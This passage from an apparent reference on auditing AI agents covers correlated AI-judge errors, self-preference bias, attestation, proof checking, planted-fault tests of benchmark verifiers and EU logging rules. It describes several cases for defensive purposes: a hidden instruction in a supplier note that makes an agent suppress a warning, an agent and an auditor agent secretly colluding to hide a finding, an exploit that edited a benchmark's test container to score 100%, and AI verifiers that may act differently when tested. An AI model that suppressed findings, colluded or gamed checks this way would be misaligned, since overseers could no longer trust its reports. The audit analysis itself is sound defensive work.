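| Kohli: 9 judges, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 10 judges from 5 small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 6 leading and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Buying the verifier from a different vendor may help less than hoped. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation fell substantially, from 0.53 within a model family to 0.34 across families. But Kohli found little difference (about 0.44 and 0.39), and the most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found no drop across providers, with a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*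 (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

An independent verifier is useful only if it is also accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the most independent pairs combined a leading model with a small open one, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time on a task where guessing gets 50%, and adding five of them to the six leading models raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-model panel got 93.3% despite its low effective number.

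The effective number can also rise while a panel's decisions become less reliable. This happened in a test where a subgroup of judges made the same mistakes on some items. The measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel's effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) notes that, because the measure is an average, it can also miss the value of a different kind of check that helps in only a small, identifiable group of cases.

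A single verifier's errors can also be correlated when it checks more of an agent's work. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on eight AI-written answers to the same question, so the eight checks gave only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A firm that tests its verifier on a thousand nearly identical invoices therefore learns less about the verifier's error rate than it would from a thousand independent checks.

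A verifier that uses the same model as the agent may also favour that model's work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average, and neither the quality of the answers nor knowledge of who wrote them explained the difference. However, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, while 9 marked them down and 3 showed no measurable bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong tendency among leading models to favour their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that such comparisons have to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. A firm that wants to use one model as both agent and verifier would have to test that model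 for favouritism.

Nearly all of these studies measure whether judges agree on the quality of text, but an audit depends on whether the verifier overlooks the same faults as the agent. *JuryProbe* (2026) comes closer by measuring how often several judges accept the same false factual claim, and it sends risky acceptances to a further check against evidence.

### Auditing a procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to an agent that checks a firm's purchases. It compares orders, invoices and delivery receipts, flags any mismatch and drafts findings. They consider four faults:

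- A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent suppress a warning.
- Someone submits an invoice twice, with different payee details the second time.
- An employee of the operator rewrites the log of warnings afterwards.
- The agent and the auditor's own agent secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

In configuration A, the agent writes a monthly report on its own warnings. This setup scores (0, 0, 0) for control, components and evidence. If the hidden instruction fooled the agent, the report will omit the warning, and nothing checks the report against what happened. There is no second agent to coordinate with.

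In configuration B, an internal audit team uses a second agent to repeat the comparisons from the provider's logs. The second agent has the same model family and tools as the first, so the audit gets (1, 0, 1). The same note may mislead the second agent, and it may miss the same duplicate. The operator can still rewrite the logs, and two agents with the same model can more easily coordinate unnoticed.

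In configuration C, an outside firm repeats the work with another vendor's model and a fixed-rule program that compares the documents. The agent's records are signed and attested, and an outsider holds the checkpoints. This configuration scores (2, 3, 3). The fixed-rule program catches the duplicate invoice, and the checkpoints expose the rewritten log. The hidden instruction may not work on a different model. The agents no longer share a vendor or tools, although they might find another way to coordinate.

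The model then gives the chance that each audit finds and reports a fault that the agent missed:

| Fault | A (0, 0, 0) | B (1, 0, 1) | C (2, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| Duplicate invoice | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Rewritten log | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Secret coordination | Does not arise | 0% | 77.3% |

The 5.9% is calculated from a miss rate of 0.10, a common-cause share of 90% and a reporting chance of 0.6. Of every 100 faults that the agent misses, 90 are common-cause misses, so the second agent misses them too. It catches about 9.9 of the other ten, because its separate miss rate is only *q* = 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. The internal team reports 60% of those, or about 5.9.

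Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed values for all three inputs rather than measuring them. When they varied the common-cause share from 80% to 95% and the reporting chance from 0.4 to 0.8, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. This figure excludes anything the human team might find by itself, so it covers only the second agent's contribution to the internal audit. Configuration C's result depends on an assumed common-cause share of 5%. If the fixed-rule program helps only with the faults it was written for, C's lowest figure falls from 77.3% to 45.8%.

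B's zeros follow from the assumption that nobody can discover a rewritten log or secret coordination without tamper-evident records, and don't depend on those numbers. The assumption is reasonable for an auditor who has only the provider's logs, but a payment on the firm's bank statement might expose a rewritten log even without such records.

Some of the declared common-cause shares look too pessimistic. For a verifier that uses a different version of the agent's model, Ghanem and Al-Bander set the share at 70%, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 under their formulas. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.42 among three Gemini models. At that correlation, the verifier would catch about half of the agent's misses, compared with 29% under the declared share. However, Hossain and colleagues compared judges with each other, not with an agent.

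Many of the faults that agents miss are not very hard to find. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Almost any kind of verifier could have noticed what went wrong in another run they describe, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

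An AI model, Claude, did the reading for this study, so the figures also show that a model can see evidence that other agents ignored. But Claude knew that the runs had failed, which makes errors much easier to find. Finding errors was also often not enough to fix them. In the 31% of runs where something flagged a problem, the response never removed the error.

### Testing the lowest-grade rule

The argument for counting only a verifier's lowest grade is that an attacker needs only one weakness, however well the verifier does on the other scales. A corrupt auditor will sign a false report, a verifier with the same blind spots as the agent will miss the same errors, and altered evidence will support a false account.

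Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the average, the lowest, and the product of an audit's three grades with the model's worst case, which is the chance of catching whichever fault the audit is least likely to reveal. Across all 64 possible combinations of grades, the average gave an audit too much credit in 92.2% of cases, the lowest grade in 26.6%, and the product in 15.6%. However, the product gave too little credit more often than the lowest grade did (34.4% compared with 23.4%). The lowest grade is therefore a defensible choice, though not clearly the best one. Its advantage over the average also depends on the assumption that self-review reports none of the faults it finds. If self-review reports 20% of them, the average ranks audits better.

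The rule has a more basic problem, which is that the three scales have no common unit. Nothing guarantees that a 2 for control protects an audit as well as a 2 for evidence, and splitting one level into two would change overall grades without changing any audit. Four further combinations show the effect:

| Audit | Grades (*P*, *S*, *E*) | Overall | Worst case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm using the agent's model | (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 8.9% |
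| Auditor appointed by a regulator, using only the provider's logs | (3, 3, 1) | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team with separate components and attested records | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 51.6% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 45.8% |

The internal team would fail the proposed minimum for high-risk systems, yet in the model it does better than an audit that just meets that minimum. The auditor appointed by a regulator has the same overall grade as the internal team but would never discover a rewritten log. Among all pairs of combinations with different overall grades, the combination with the higher grade had a better worst case in 70.5% of pairs, an equal one in 24.2% and a worse one in 5.4%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. They call their proposed minimums placeholders.

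These results depend on which faults are listed. None of the four faults requires attested records to detect, so raising the evidence grade from 2 to 3 doesn't improve the model's results. If the list also included an operator that invents records before anyone else holds a checkpoint, the worst case for the proposed high-risk minimum would drop from 45.8% to zero.

Toeda's other correction concerns the claim that one verifier with different components beats any number of similar ones. The original comparison assumed that this verifier was perfectly independent, so that it and the agent would both miss only 1% of faults. With the declared shares, they would both miss 4.91% if the verifier came from another vendor and 1.41% if it shared no AI components with the agent. The verifier from another vendor still beats any panel that uses the agent's own model, if the lowest rate such a panel can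 reach is close to the declared 9%. Toeda's rerun confirms the arithmetic, but it cannot show whether the inputs are right.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose an experiment in which verifiers with different *S* grades look for known faults planted in agents' work. Some would work in panels of three or more, because the effects of a floor and of varying difficulty can't be told apart with only two reviewers. They also want to add false alarms to the model, because a verifier that flagged every invoice would currently get a perfect detection score.

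## What must still be trusted after a verifier is added

Even an audit with the top grade on all three of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales relies on a processor, software and a set of keys that somebody has to vouch for. A sceptic would be partly right to argue that verification makes no progress because every check creates something else to check.

### The regress argument

Take the program from the start of this reference that compares the agent's log with the mail gateway's every night. The sceptic argues as follows:

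1. The program's answer is reliable only if its whole trusted base is sound: its code, its inputs, the keys that sign those inputs, the hardware it runs on, and the specification of what it should look for.
2. Each of these can fail.
3. To find out whether one of them has failed, somebody has to check it, and whatever does the checking is another verifier with its own trusted base.
4. The same is true of that verifier and of every later one, so the chain either never ends or ends in something that nobody has checked.

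The sceptic concludes that the firm is no better off than when it simply trusted the agent's log.

The second premise can fail in several ways. A bug might make the program skip emails sent at midnight, or the gateway's export might be cut short. Someone who stole the gateway's signing key could forge its records, and an administrator could alter the program while it ran. The specification might compare recipients but ignore attachments. Programs that score AI agents on benchmarks have had similar failures. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent could modify, and accepted whatever results came out of it.

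Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic version of the argument in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler turns the source code that people write into an executable file, which a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first inserted a secret way into the login program whenever the compiler compiled it. The second inserted both additions into any new copy of the compiler. Thompson could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code, and every later copy would still contain them. Someone who read every line of both programs' source code would find nothing wrong. Examining the executable files might not help either, because the tools for doing so are also programs that somebody had to compile. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not entirely write yourself.

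### Why an unfinished chain can still help

The sceptic is right that something always remains unchecked. But it follows that nothing is gained only if one unchecked thing is as bad as any other, and that is false. A verifier can change what a firm has to trust in several ways:

- **Moving trust.** The firm relies on the gateway's staff instead of the team that runs the agent. This helps only if the staff are more reliable or have less to gain from a false record.
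- **Shrinking it.** A person can read the short matching rules that Dai and colleagues wrote for each log format, but nobody can read the billions of numbers inside a language model.
- **Spreading it.** A false result requires two or more parties to fail together.
- **Making failure visible.** An operator can still rewrite its log after sending the customer a checkpoint, but the customer can find out.

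The third premise also overstates how much work checking takes. Someone can review a comparison program once, and the firm can then run it every night for years.

David A. Wheeler's reply to Thompson, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, spreads trust across two compilers. The method is called *diverse double-compiling*. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself from its published source code, and the test goes like this:

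1. Compile that source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although the file itself will look different.
2. Use the result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler's own file, bit for bit.

If the source code accurately describes the suspect compiler, the files should be identical. An addition missing from the source code makes them differ. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it exposed the one that had been deliberately corrupted.

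The second compiler can have flaws, and even hidden additions of its own, as long as they don't affect this test. An attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, which is much harder than corrupting one. Somebody still has to read the source code, because a match shows only that the file corresponds to it. The method also requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same input. It could help a firm check the tools that built its comparison program, but it could not reveal a hidden tendency in an AI model that reads logs.

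### A small checker for a large proof

Proof checkers are the best example of how a verifier can reduce what must be trusted. Finding a mathematical proof can take enormous effort, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The checker can be a small program, and if it is sound, it rejects any wrong proof, no matter who wrote it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applied this to ordinary software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody has to read them.

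Because Rocq checks the proofs, Claude no longer has to be trusted to write them correctly. But Claude also wrote the specifications, by converting tests that feed a library many inputs to find crashes. Rocq can confirm that a proof meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in its proof. So far, the work covers only single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a simulated version of Linux. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody has to write down how a program should behave before an AI can prove that it does, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

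The same gap could affect an audit of the March emails. Suppose Claude proved that the firm's comparison program reports every delivery that lacks a grant for the same recipient. Even if the proof were flawless, the program would pass an email that sent the wrong attachment to the right person, although Policy P-7 requires the grant to match the attachment too. A person who understands the policy still has to check the specification, but reading that one sentence is much easier than reading the whole program.

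A proof checker can also have bugs. When mathematicians checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, they ran it through several checkers, some written in other programming languages by outside developers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The groups also exported the proof as plain data, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the checking. They certified the statement too, because a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would not have settled the question. The proofs about the checkers also need checking, but a false result would have to get past several separately written programs.

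FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and outside collaborators, produces a proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. It has a fast verifier for daily use and a slow one written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the two agreed on every test proof. Somebody still has to check by hand that the paper, the formally proved protocol and the running code all describe the same system, because the team does not promise that they do, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

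After a proof, the firm still has to trust the specification, the checker and the machine that ran it. It also has to trust the data the proved program receives. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography or special hardware can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report was correct.

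### Hardware that signs for a program

FlashProve's proofs need about 72 times as much computing as normal use of the model. *Attestation* is much cheaper, because a processor simply signs a statement about which program it is running. It relies on a **trusted execution environment**, a protected part of a processor that keeps a program's memory out of reach of the machine's owner. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a typical sequence:

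1. **Measurement.** When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of its code and initial memory.
2. **New keys.** The program creates a pair of keys, and the private one never leaves the protected memory.
3. **Signature.** The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement, the program's public key and a number unique to the session. The signing key traces back to the processor's manufacturer.
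4. **Remote check.** A customer elsewhere verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the published program. The session number shows that the statement is not an old one.
5. **Use.** The customer can now attribute anything signed with the program's private key to that program.

If all this works, the operator cannot secretly substitute another program. In exchange, the customer has to trust:

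- the manufacturer, both to protect its keys and to design a sound processor;
- the published program, which somebody has to read;
- whoever decides which measurements are acceptable. The standard architecture, set out by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, separates the party that appraises the evidence from the party that relies on the result. A later IETF draft lists trust in the appraiser as one of the architecture's requirements;
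- the program's state since it started. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as well established, but attestation during a run as "largely undefined".

Researchers have published many attacks on attested hardware. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a flaw in Caliptra, a component that anchors a chip's security, that could have let it run unverified firmware. Intel and AMD have responded to some of the published attacks by saying that their products are not designed to resist someone with physical access to the machine. An operator with its own servers has that access, so a customer who distrusts the operator would be safer if the agent ran in a data centre that someone else controlled.

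Even perfect hardware would only identify which program is running. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that an attested credential shows that a trusted process is running but does not guarantee what it will do next. This matters more for an AI agent than for ordinary software, because the same model can behave very differently depending on what it reads.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed standard for combining attestation with a record of an agent's run. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to an industry body, the Linux Foundation (2026), in August 2026. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the page for an early version of the software, gives a sample record for a payments agent. It contains:

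- the model's name and a hash of its weights;
- the type of processor and its measurement of the software;
- a hash of the policy, and whether the software was enforcing it;
- a hash of the tool-call transcript, and the number of calls, in this case three;
- an outside verifier's appraisal, and a link to a public registry.

OPAQUE argues, correctly, that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force during a run (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). A TRACE record is better evidence than a policy document, but if it lists three calls, those are only the calls that passed through the software that made the record. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) adds that a record does not prove that the agent's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. The Linux Foundation is a neutral steward of the format, but every record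 still depends on a signature from hardware designed by a company such as AMD or Intel.

### An AI auditor inside the hardware

Rowstron's own proposal uses attested hardware for the audit itself, so that an outsider can learn something about a company's private files, such as source code, without seeing them. An AI auditor runs in the protected environment, where it can read the files but can only answer "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An answer with four possible values reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, which is too little to copy a program or a 256-bit key. The company must commit to a hash of every file before the first question. The company and the AI auditor then both sign a hash chain that covers everything the auditor reads.

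Rowstron tested this on 21 computer science papers with public code. The system returned yes for 18 when asked whether the code implemented the paper, partly for two and no for one, and those last three answers looked correct on inspection. When Rowstron replaced each paper with a randomly chosen wrong one, the system returned no all 21 times. This is a useful control, though an unrelated paper is much easier to detect than a small discrepancy.

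Three other questions were only about the code, such as whether it seemed complete. Swapping the paper should not have changed those answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. The system was therefore much less reliable on matters of judgement. Rowstron also had the coding tool Gemini CLI answer the same questions with full access to the files. Gemini CLI agreed with the system on every question about whether the code and paper matched, but both used the same model, so they may have made the same mistakes.

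The test also required more trust than the design suggests. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware, so the experiment only simulated attestation. The AI model ran on its provider's servers, outside the protected environment, because leading models perform better than the small ones that fit inside. The company would therefore have to trust the provider with its files.

A dishonest company could also give the AI auditor a file with a hidden instruction to answer "true". The design does not prevent this and relies on the signed chain to prove afterwards that the auditor read that file. But only the company can decrypt the detailed record, so the outsider may need a court order to see the evidence. The outsider also cannot tell from the hashes whether the company actually uses the files it supplied.

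### Witnesses who would have to collude

Certificate Transparency spreads trust across several organisations. Chrome, for example, normally accepts a website's certificate only if logs run by at least two different operators have promised to publish it. A firm can also spread trust by having several witnesses sign the checkpoints of its agent's log, as in the key directory that Valsorda describes.

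The protection depends on how many signatures customers require. If customers accept any checkpoint signed by *k* of *n* witnesses, a dishonest operator can show them two different histories only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses sign both. But if *n* − *k* + 1 witnesses stop working, nobody can get a checkpoint accepted. The table assumes that each witness has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others.

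| Witnesses (*n*) | Signatures required (*k*) | Witnesses that must collude | Chance that enough are corrupt | Failures that stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 14.3% | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.4% | 3 |

Requiring signatures from two of three witnesses is worse at preventing this fraud than relying on a single witness, because the operator needs only one corrupt witness, and it can be any of the three. It is more reliable, however, because the system keeps running if one witness fails. Requiring signatures from five of seven witnesses is better than relying on a single witness both at preventing the fraud and at keeping the system running. The advantage shrinks if the witnesses share software or staff.

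Customers still have to trust that not enough witnesses will collude to deceive them, and that the list of the witnesses' public keys is genuine. Somebody also has to read the log, because witnesses do not judge its entries. Similarly, Certificate Transparency logs make a false certificate for a bank's website public, but the bank has to be watching the logs to notice it.

### Testing a verifier on planted faults

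A firm can also test its verifier on cases where the firm already knows the answer. For example, it could hide an unapproved email among a thousand approved ones and see whether the verifier reports it. The test doesn't require reading the verifier's code, so it works for AI models as well as ordinary programs.

Zhang and colleagues used this approach on the verifiers that score AI agents on benchmarks. When a task had a reference solution, they derived several kinds of test case from it. The verifier should accept the reference solution and a correct but slightly different *equivalent*. It should reject an attempt that does nothing and a *near-miss*, which has one step missing or one value slightly wrong. On two benchmarks, the team also deleted one check at a time from the verifier. If no test case revealed the deletion, the test cases were too weak.

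| Benchmark | How it judges an agent | Defects that the tests confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | A separate program for each task | 27 of 82 programs accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one |
| τ²-bench | Mainly by comparing databases | 33 of 146 tasks accepted a near-miss; in 24 more, doing nothing passed the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | Hand-written tests | 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a solution with a piece missing |
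| MCP-Atlas | An AI judge | 72 of 500 verdicts changed when the judge saw the same answer twice |

One of the defective grading programs in Agents' Last Exam scored a data-processing task by comparing five totals. It never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to an answer that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". A verifier with this flaw could approve a month of payments to the wrong people if the totals were right.

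Agents' Last Exam has about 43,000 lines of scoring code, and the team had an AI auditor search it for defects. They then had to check the auditor, which they did in four ways:

1. They confirmed that the code cited in each finding existed. Of 723 findings, 715 passed.
2. A second AI agent tried to refute each finding, and any doubt counted against it. This left 158.
3. For 70 findings, they ran an example against the real scoring program. The result confirmed 36 findings and refuted two. One example failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because even the reference solution did not get full marks on the team's machines.
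4. They gave the auditor one verifier written to be correct and another with a planted defect. It reported nothing wrong with the first and found the defect in the second.

The 36 confirmed findings affect 27 of the 82 programs. Other findings survived the second agent but were never confirmed by running an example. If those are also correct, the total rises to 62 programs.

The fourth check is weak evidence because an auditor that finds only half of all defects would still find a single planted defect half the time. To be 95% confident that an auditor finds at least 95% of defects of a given kind, a team would have to plant 59 such defects and see the auditor find them all, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

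The count of 27 doesn't depend on the auditor's reliability, however, because each of those programs gave a wrong result when the team ran it. If the auditor missed other defects, the true number is higher. The final check relies on an experiment that anyone can repeat and a judgement that the program's answer was wrong.

Replacing a faulty verifier can introduce the opposite fault. *Veritas* describes a tool that has AI models write new verifiers. On the Terminal-Bench benchmark, these verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, whereas the official verifiers more often erred by accepting wrong answers. A firm would therefore have to plant both good and bad cases to test a verifier.

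After such tests, the firm still has to trust that the planted faults resemble the real ones and that nobody has changed the verifier since. An attacker may choose a kind of fault that the firm never thought to plant. If the verifier is an AI model, it may also detect a test and behave differently in real use.

### The claim that no operation can go undetected

Gupta (2025) claims in *Verifiability-First Agents* that under the proposed design "an agent cannot perform an undetected operation". Each tool call passes through a software layer that hashes its inputs and outputs, and a local service signs a receipt for the call. Smaller AI models and fixed rules then check the receipts against a written statement of what the agent may do. The service rejects any call that arrives without a receipt.

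The claim assumes that every action the agent can take passes through this layer. Gupta's argument covers "every valid tool interaction", which excludes actions the agent takes by another route. If the agent runs a script that sends ten emails, for example, the layer might issue one receipt for the command and none for the emails. Khare makes a similar point about AgentTrace, a monitoring tool that can stop the process it started but not actions outside that process. Valid receipts alone are therefore not enough to meet Zhao's coverage condition.

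Gupta's results do not support such a strong claim. In 150 test runs, the receipts were good enough to reconstruct the full sequence of actions only 85% of the time. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The false-alarm rate is under 7% in one place and 9% in another. The paper reports that the system detected problems 12.4% faster than ordinary log monitoring, but the times in its table, 11.9 and 21.8 seconds, imply 45%.

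A designer can make the assumption closer to true by closing the other routes, as Dai and colleagues did for the network in their GPT-5.5 runs. A receipt layer in place of their relay program would handle all network traffic if the sandbox had no holes, so the sandbox would become part of the trusted base.

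## What must be recorded, and what recording costs

A software layer that all of an agent's traffic passes through can keep a copy of everything. European law requires much less recording than that and leaves most choices about records to the firms that build and run agents.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for *high-risk* systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that affects the safety of regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only emails invoices would probably not count. For agents that do, three articles matter:

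- Article 12 requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the records must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help both its maker and its users to monitor it.
- Article 19 makes *providers*, the firms that develop such systems, keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* sets out.
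- Article 26 makes *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* makes an exception where other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

Article 26 covers only logs that the AI system generates. Under that wording, a firm could keep its agent's log for six months but delete the mail gateway's log after a week. An auditor who arrived in the third month would have the agent's log but no outside record to compare it with.

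None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Firms often replace an agent's model or add tools, and the transitional rule does not specify whether such an upgrade counts as a significant change.

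### What the rules leave open

Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. It has no such list for agents. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, and Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't establish which records would settle a particular claim. The article also doesn't require hash chains or signatures. A log with only the name and time of every tool call might therefore satisfy the Act without showing who received an email or who approved it.

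Technical standards may fill some of these gaps, but the two most relevant ones were unfinished in mid-2026. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft. ISO then listed it as "under publication". Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. CEN, the European standards body, sent the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to its members for comment in May. The amended Act also requires the European Commission to write guidelines on how to apply Articles 12 and 26.

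The Internet Engineering Task Force's drafts are more specific about agents, and *AI-Auth* requires audit records that reveal tampering. However, Zhao points out that a "must" in such a draft applies only to software that implements the draft and creates no legal duty.

### Eight things to record about an action

Bindschaedler and colleagues have a more detailed answer. Their Flight Recorder makes one entry for each action, with eight fields. For the agent that pays bills, the entry for a $980 payment might contain the following:

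| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Pay supplier 17 $980 |
| Policy evaluation | The rules checked, their verdicts and the policy version | Over $500, so a person must approve |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what the approver saw | The finance manager, at 10:02, with the invoice on screen |
| Execution | The command as the software actually sent it | The request to the bank |
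| Effects | The response, the change made or the error | The bank's confirmation number |
| Context | The documents and earlier outputs the action drew on, and the environment | A hash of the invoice; the live payment system |
| Code | Hashes of the agent and its tools | The version of the payment tool |
| Delegation | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | The purchasing agent, for payments up to $1,000 |

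Separate fields for intent and execution let an auditor see what the model tried to do as well as what happened. If a recorder with these fields had seen the calls that SWE-agent refused, it would have logged each one as an intent with no execution. The approval field records more than the authorisation server's log in the March example, because it includes what the approver was shown, though not whether they read it.

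Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the record because its form varies between models and versions, it may contain confidential material, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. An auditor therefore sees the action the model proposed, but not the model's account of why it proposed it.

### Delay and storage

Software around the agent can fill in all eight fields without the model writing anything extra. Recording mainly takes time and disk space. To measure both, Bindschaedler and colleagues added one layer of protection at a time and recorded 10,000 synthetic events in each of 30 runs. The times below are in microseconds (µs, millionths of a second).

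| Version of the recorder | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Eight fields in a binary format | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| With trees over batches of 100 | 48.8 µs | 4,068 µs | 512 |
| With signed checkpoints | 47.6 µs | 30,021 µs | 512 |

With every layer on, recording 100,000 actions at the median of 47.6 µs each takes about 5 seconds. The paper describes this as added delay, which is right for an agent that previously had no log. For an agent that already had a plain text log, the full recorder would add only 27 µs per action, or less than 3 seconds in total. On 38 real events from SWE-agent, the full recorder took about 14 µs longer than the plain log, because real events filled in fewer fields.

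The median doesn't reflect the slow events. Closing a batch of 100 and signing the blockchain transaction for its checkpoint takes about 30 milliseconds, excluding the time the network takes to accept the transaction. A run of 100,000 actions has 1,000 such pauses, which add about 30 seconds if the agent waits for each one, for a total of 35 seconds. A production system could do this work in the background, as the team recommends.

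100,000 entries of 512 bytes each take up 51 MB, compared with 27 MB for the plain text log. That is small, but the synthetic events were short, and real tool calls can return whole files. If each action returned 10 kilobytes of output and the firm kept it all, the output alone would take up a gigabyte.

### Checking each action before it happens

Recording takes longer when the same software also decides whether an action may go ahead. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 ms for Aegis, the gate that checks each tool call and signs a record of its decision. Of 1,000 calls, 5% were delayed by more than 14.7 ms and 1% by more than 23.1 ms. These delays include extracting the call's arguments, sending them to the checking service and back, classifying them and applying the policy.

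At 8.3 ms per action, the gate adds 830 seconds, or about 14 minutes, to 100,000 actions. That is about 170 times the Flight Recorder's 5 seconds, but the two teams tested different software doing different jobs, so the gap mostly reflects the extra work of checking. Both delays are small compared with the time the model takes to respond, which Nian and colleagues put at 1 to 30 seconds for a typical response. Even at 1 second each, 100,000 responses take nearly 28 hours, and the gate adds less than 1% to that.

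The gate's delay matters more when the tools are fast. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a similar gate, still under construction, that checks each call against a signed permission. It aims to delay 95% of calls by no more than 5% of a typical tool's running time. Aegis would meet that target only if a typical tool took at least 294 ms (14.7 ms ÷ 0.05). Many web services take that long, but a quick database lookup does not. Racioppi has not yet reported measurements.

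Human review could easily cost more than running the software. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 harmless calls would produce 1,200 false alarms, and a person spending one minute on each would need 20 hours to clear them. The true rate could be quite different because the sample is so small, but even a quarter of the measured rate would mean five hours of review.

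An operator must also decide what happens when the recorder fails. *Mandato* blocks calls whenever it can't check them, so no call can go through unrecorded while the gate is down. A gate that worked 99.9% of the time would then stop the agent for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The Flight Recorder lets the agent continue if the blockchain is unreachable, which leaves a longer stretch of history without a checkpoint.

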